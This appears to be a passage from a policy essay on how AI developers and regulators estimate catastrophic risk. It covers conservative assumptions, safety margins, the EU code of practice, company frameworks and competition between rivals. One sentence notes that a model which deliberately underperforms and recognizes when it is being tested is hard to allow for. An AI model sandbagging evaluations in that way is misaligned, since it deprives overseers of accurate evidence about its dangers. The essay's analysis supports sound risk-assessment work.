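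Another study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had 57 participants answer biology questions or complete programming tasks on a computer. Such tasks are cheaper to study than laboratory work, but they can't show whether people could do that work by hand, which is where many participants in the laboratory trial failed.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

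A risk model includes only the scenarios its authors thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main weakness of current estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. Many possible disasters have never happened, and there are some that nobody has thought of, but people tend to assume that the worst event on record is about as bad as things can get.

The remedy they propose comes from insurance. A US government program asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues want one group to keep writing detailed accounts of AI disasters and a separate group of underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. They calculate how much an analyst who skips this exercise would underestimate the expected loss:

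*shortfall = (1 − chance of noticing the scenario anyway) × yearly probability × loss*

If a disaster that would cost $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $500 million a year. An analyst with a one in five chance of thinking of the disaster would, on average, leave out $400 million a year. The analyst would also understate the uncertainty.

This result assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. If they are ten times too high, speculation replaces a shortfall of $400 million with an overestimate of $4.5 billion. Carpenter and colleagues call this danger "hyperanxiety" and expect that requiring detailed stories will keep implausible fears in check. The requirement may do the opposite, because each added detail makes a story less likely but can make it easier to believe.

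The SaferAI team concedes that its choice of scenarios favors attacks that were common in the past. Murray and colleagues reply that their estimates look only 12 months ahead, and that new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk in that time. They also recommend estimating rare disasters separately. The reply is reasonable for ransomware, which causes losses every year, but weaker for catastrophes, because even a very unlikely new kind of attack can account for most of the mean harm if it does enough damage.

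### False precision

Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision". One of them, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, worked on both papers about the cyber risk models, so the warning comes partly from someone who does this kind of modelling. A figure such as $95 million a year looks like a measurement even if it comes from nine people's guesses about what results on a set of hacking puzzles imply for crime.

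Dividing an attack into more steps can make this worse. An expert who estimates how often a government's hackers get into a network can draw on everything they know about past break-ins. If the risk model instead uses estimates for particular methods, it will leave out some of the ways in. Experts may also picture a different attack for each estimate, and the result of multiplying their estimates may then not correspond to any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues acknowledge both problems and divide a step only when they think this makes it easier to estimate.

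The main argument for these models is that explicit numbers are easier to correct than words. Two experts can agree that AI "significantly" increases the risk of ransomware without noticing that one means 20 percent and the other means tenfold. A team can also check numbers against actual losses. If its risk model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay flat, the team will know that it has to revise its estimates.

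That test works best for common crimes, and even there the data are poor, because many victims keep quiet and attackers rarely publicize their failures. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a year without one is consistent with both a low and a moderately high estimate. Researchers can still use the numbers to find where two experts disagree, for instance about whether criminals could get past a company's safeguards, and then test that step directly.

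## Rules that frontier model risk estimates could adopt

A company that estimates the harm its AI model might do has to choose how cautious to be, and outsiders have to work out how cautious it was. Regulators of chemicals and reactors have dealt with both problems for decades. Their successes and mistakes suggest five rules that AI companies could adopt:

1. For each assumption described as "conservative", say which error it guards against.
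2. Screen models with protective assumptions, then make a realistic estimate for any model that fails the screen.
3. Publish the protective default assumptions, with the standard of evidence for leaving them.
4. Report a probability distribution of the harm, with its mean and an upper percentile.
5. Add the safety margin once, openly, in the decision.

A company can follow both the rule about defaults and the rule about margins, even though a protective default puts caution into the estimate and the margin rule keeps it out. It can use the defaults for screening and replace them with ranges of plausible values in the realistic estimate. If it knows too little about some quantity to give a range, it has to keep the default and should not also add a margin for the same gap in knowledge.

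### One model and three ways of deciding

Suppose a company is deciding whether to put safeguards on a new model. The safeguards cost 5, in whatever unit the company uses, and would prevent all the harm. Without them, the model will cause a loss of 100 if it is dangerous and no loss if it isn't. After a first round of tests, assessors estimate a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous. After better tests, they lower their estimate to 3 percent.

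The company could act on the most likely case, on an upper bound (here the 99th percentile), or on the mean, which weighs the loss by its probability:

| Basis for the decision | Estimated loss at 20% | Safeguards? | Estimated loss at 3% | Safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely case | 0 | No | 0 | No |
| Upper bound | 100 | Yes | 100 | Yes |
| Mean | 20 | Yes | 3 | No |

Only the mean changes when the tests improve. It also leads to the decision with the lower expected cost both times, because paying 5 is better than an expected loss of 20 but worse than an expected loss of 3. This is the *C*/*L* rule with a threshold of 5 percent.

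Whether the upper bound or the most likely case is the worse guide depends on the mix of models. With one model at 20 percent and one at 3 percent, the expected loss is 23 if neither is guarded, 10 if both are, and 8 if the probabilities are weighed and only the first is guarded. With one model at 20 percent and eight at 3 percent, the figures are 44, 45 and 29, so guarding every model is slightly worse than guarding none.

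The choice of percentile matters too. When the chance of danger is 3 percent, the 95th percentile of the loss is zero, so a company that used it would skip the safeguards. A company that used the mean would do the same, but only because the safeguards cost 5 percent of the loss. If they cost 1 percent, they would be worth having, but the 95th percentile would still be zero and the company that used it would still skip them.

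A company that reported the distribution would show the difference most directly, because readers would see the mean fall from 20 to 3 while the 99th percentile stayed at 100. The margin rule would stop anyone from hiding caution in the estimates. If the assessors doubled 3 percent to 6 percent to be safe, the expected loss would become 6, and the company would pay for safeguards without anyone having openly decided to be cautious. If the executives also doubled the loss, the figure would be 12. Under the margin rule, the assessors would report 3 percent, and the executives could announce that they count irreversible losses double. The company would still install the safeguards, but readers could dispute the reason.

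The other rules would reveal less. Labels would show that acting on the upper bound guards against misses and acting on the most likely case guards against false alarms, but they would be the same at 20 and 3 percent. The screen would flag the model in both cases because it might cause a loss of 100, and only the realistic estimate would distinguish them. If the published default were to treat the model as dangerous, the outcome at 3 percent would depend on the standard of evidence. Under plausible conservatism, the safeguards would stay as long as experts found the danger plausible.

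### The EU code of practice

In July 2025 the European Union published the final version of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission's AI Office began enforcing against such companies on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The code contains something close to each of the five rules:

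| Rule | Closest provision in the code | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Label the error | Companies explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model | Which way each assumption leans |
| Screen, then estimate | Lighter tests during development, and fewer duties for models no riskier than an earlier one | Whether the screen is protective |
| Publish defaults | Companies recognize the precautionary principle and list conditions that would undermine their case for safety | What the defaults are, and when to leave them |
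| Report a distribution | Companies estimate probability and severity | Whether to use numbers, since "moderate" is an acceptable answer |
| Add one open margin | Companies add a safety margin and describe it to the AI Office | Its size, and whether other margins come on top |

The provision on margins is the most developed. A company must set criteria for how much of each risk it will accept, then apply them with a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk (such as a model that improves after the tests), the assessment (such as weak elicitation), and the safeguards (which attackers may get around).

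The code also suggests considering the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is a good idea, but correcting for past underestimates only makes an assessment realistic, so the company would still need to add a margin.

A different margin applies when a company wants to skip some requirements, including outside testing, because a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". The main weakness is that a company may choose as its reference any model that came out before the code did, provided it knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable. It can therefore treat an old model as safe without ever having shown that it is, whereas a screening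 rule should assume a model is risky until there is evidence that it is safe.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies set their own level of acceptable risk but must do so in advance, so that they can't adjust it just before a release. They can still revise their frameworks between releases if they record how and why. The margins are also only partly public, because the AI Office receives the full report but companies publish only summaries, where necessary.

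### Developers' frameworks and safety cases

Developers' own documents use similarly vague words. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a template that companies can adapt, uses the phrase "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty". Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

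These phrases let a company match its precautions to its evidence, but outsiders can't check whether it has done so. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are easier to check because they are a separate level below the critical one. Anthropic's original policy had a numerical margin, the sixfold buffer in effective compute, though the company never fully established it.

Companies sometimes follow the labeling rule already. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This wording shows that OpenAI was guarding against missing a dangerous capability and had not demonstrated one. Anthropic was similarly clear when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards without proof that the model needed them.

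The EU's Joint Research Centre recommends something like the screening rule, with the more rigorous and costly safety tests reserved for some models. This only works if the cheap tests rarely miss a dangerous model. If they miss 30 percent of dangerous models, those models never get the rigorous tests, so even perfect rigorous tests would not catch them.

Some researchers want developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes how AI researchers have written them. One example it discusses includes the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with test results attached but no argument for why they support the claim. The claim also leaves no room for uncertainty, although a system's failure on tests can't show that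 the risk is zero.

Navaie asks safety researchers for "very conservative inference". From the context, this means requiring strong evidence before concluding that a system is safe. But statisticians usually call a test conservative if it requires strong evidence to find an effect. In a trial of whether AI helps novices make weapons, the effect is the danger, so a conservative test would be more likely to miss it. A researcher who followed the advice without asking which error to avoid could do the opposite of what Navaie intended.

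Navaie also checked ten papers on AI alignment for good practice. Nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risk, but none cited independent verification of its main claim. This suggests that researchers find admitting uncertainty easier than having someone else measure it, though the sample is tiny and only Navaie coded it.

### Whether the lessons transfer to AI

The rules for chemicals and reactors could be useless for AI, most obviously because data on AI failures is scarce. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't think a target like that makes sense for AI, which lacks "actuarial base-rate data, well-defined failure modes, and stationary dynamics". But Navaie thinks AI should keep the principle that a claim of safety needs stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse.

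Reactor analysts were also short of data, but Rasmussen's team could use failure rates for individual parts such as pumps. Nobody has comparable figures for the ways an AI model might go wrong. AI testers, however, can run a model thousands of times, which can tell them a lot about what it does in tests but much less about how often it would cause harm outside them. A company that reports a distribution should say which parts come from measurements and which from experts' guesses.

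AI also changes much faster. EPA has argued about formaldehyde for decades, whereas METR's time horizons would triple in six months if the current trend continued. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI risk management lacks a "stable scientific consensus". If companies needed a consensus to drop a protective default, as Finkel proposed for chemicals, they might never drop one. Waiting for a consensus that a model is dangerous would be worse, because the model might be obsolete by then.

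One remedy is to give reassuring findings an expiry date. Under the EU code, a company must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. Unchanged models are exempt from this schedule, even though people may have found better ways to use them. But the company must also update the report whenever it has reason to believe its case for safety no longer holds.

Risks from criminals are harder to estimate than risks from a chemical like benzene, because criminals look for gaps in safeguards. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out that when an opponent is good at finding gaps, defending 99 percent of the possible routes can mean stopping only 1 percent of attacks. If a safeguard blocks 99 of 100 ways to extract dangerous instructions, a single random attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, but someone who can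 keep trying will find the open route and can then tell everyone else. An average over random attempts would therefore badly understate the risk.

The rules are still useful here, but they need a different estimate. The screen has to assume that attackers adapt, and the distribution has to include the chance that they share what they learn. The EU code partly does this by requiring testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. A model that underperforms on purpose is harder to allow for, because better testers may not help if the model recognizes the test. Adversaries also limit how much a company can disclose, but it can publish the size of its margin without revealing which attacks came closest to succeeding.

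Finally, AI developers assess their own products. Reactor companies also run their own accident calculations, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews their methods and can refuse a license. The AI Office is new to this role. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit.

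The code requires outside testing of most new models in its scope. If a company searches early and finds no qualified tester, it can go ahead, but it must count the missing test as extra uncertainty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold.

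Labels, published defaults and open margins matter more when companies assess their own models. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose whichever "conservative" assumption favors release. This is harder to do if the company has committed to its defaults beforehand and must name the error it is guarding against.

Feakins and colleagues think the older methods do transfer to AI, and that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the dangers at every stage of development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An AI safety case that consists mostly of tests before release risks becoming "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made.

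The criticism is fair, although AI developers can't yet explain most of what their models do the way aircraft engineers can usually explain why a wing holds. The five rules require less than a full safety case because they concern how to state and use an estimate. The numbers from other fields transfer least well to AI, because EPA could check its factors of 10 against studies of many chemicals, and nobody has a similar set of AI models whose true danger is known.

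### The case for stronger caution

Collman and colleagues published their critique through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, though they speak only for themselves. They begin with the size of the possible loss, arguing that a bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, while leading AI developers themselves discuss human extinction.

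Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none stated how much risk would be acceptable after safeguards or described any way to assign probabilities. Several frameworks treated test results as the upper limit of what a model could do. The companies also concentrated on dangers they had already identified. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding is a reason to report high uncertainty, not to leave the risk out.

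They want companies to estimate the chances of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, failing to detect it and failing to contain it. Suppose these chances are 5, 10 and 20 percent for a model that has such an ability. Each stage usually works, but the company succeeds at all three only 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 68 percent of the time, so the danger gets past it almost a third of the time.

Companies might answer that such numbers would be guesses. Collman and colleagues accept this, but point out that NASA publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They also suspect that companies avoid giving numbers because an honest total would make them look reckless. Companies could also be leaving the numbers out because they sincerely believe that nobody can estimate them.

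The versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks that they reviewed are no longer current. Anthropic now has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. This answers part of the criticism, though Anthropic rates risk mostly in words rather than numbers. It has moved further away in another respect, because its current policy doesn't unconditionally commit it to pausing if it can't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI recalls the original did.

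A large potential loss is a good reason for stronger precautions, but not for inflating probabilities. If the loss in the test case were 10,000 instead of 100, safeguards costing 5 would be worth having at any probability above 0.05 percent, so the company should install them whether the probability is 3 percent or 20 percent. A pause that cost 1,000 would be worth it only above 10 percent, so it would be justified at 20 percent but not at 3 percent.

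### Lost benefits and delay

Strict safeguards also stop useful work. Suppose a biology filter screens a million legitimate conversations and 100 dangerous ones. If it catches 95 percent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the legitimate ones, it blocks 10,000 legitimate conversations to stop 95 dangerous ones. If each wrongly blocked conversation wastes $20 of someone's time, the total loss is $200,000, which is little compared with the value of even a small chance of preventing a catastrophic attack. The loss is far larger if one of the blocked users was close to developing a new vaccine.

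The EU code's preamble encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" and acknowledges that such precision takes more effort. The code's provision on margins does not warn against making them too wide. EPA's policy at least rules out "grossly" overestimating risks. Unnecessary restrictions may also lead users and officials to discount later warnings, as Nichols and Zeckhauser feared inflated cancer estimates would.

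Delay can also lead to deaths. If a six-month pause held up a treatment that would save 50,000 people a year, about 25,000 would die. Counting lives alone, the pause would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about three in a million, since extinction would kill eight billion people. Because that threshold is so low, the case for pausing depends almost entirely on whether a pause would make extinction more or less likely.

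### Rivals who take no precautions

Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer might increase risk. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI may likewise adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that he expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but noted that the company had always reserved the right to revise those commitments if rivals made none.

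Safeguards prevent less harm if people who would misuse the model can switch to an unguarded rival. In the test case, safeguards prevent an expected loss of 20 when the chance of danger is 20 percent. If half of those people would switch, the safeguards prevent a loss of only 10, which still exceeds their cost of 5. If more than three quarters would switch, the safeguards cost more than the loss they prevent.

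But every company can make this argument about the others. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models, and anyone one company blocks will switch to the other. Safeguards at only one company would cost 5 and prevent nothing, while safeguards at both would cost 10 in total and prevent an expected loss of 20. Each company is right that acting alone is pointless, but both would be better off under a rule that required safeguards at both. Anthropic itself thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

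Comparisons with rivals also belong in the decision about whether to go ahead with a model, not in the estimate of its risk, because a careless competitor doesn't make a company's own model any safer. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy accordingly requires the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from everyone else's models. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

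Version 3.1 also commits Anthropic to delaying a model capable of automating AI research in two cases. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its leading competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic has several close rivals and one of them is careless, though Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.
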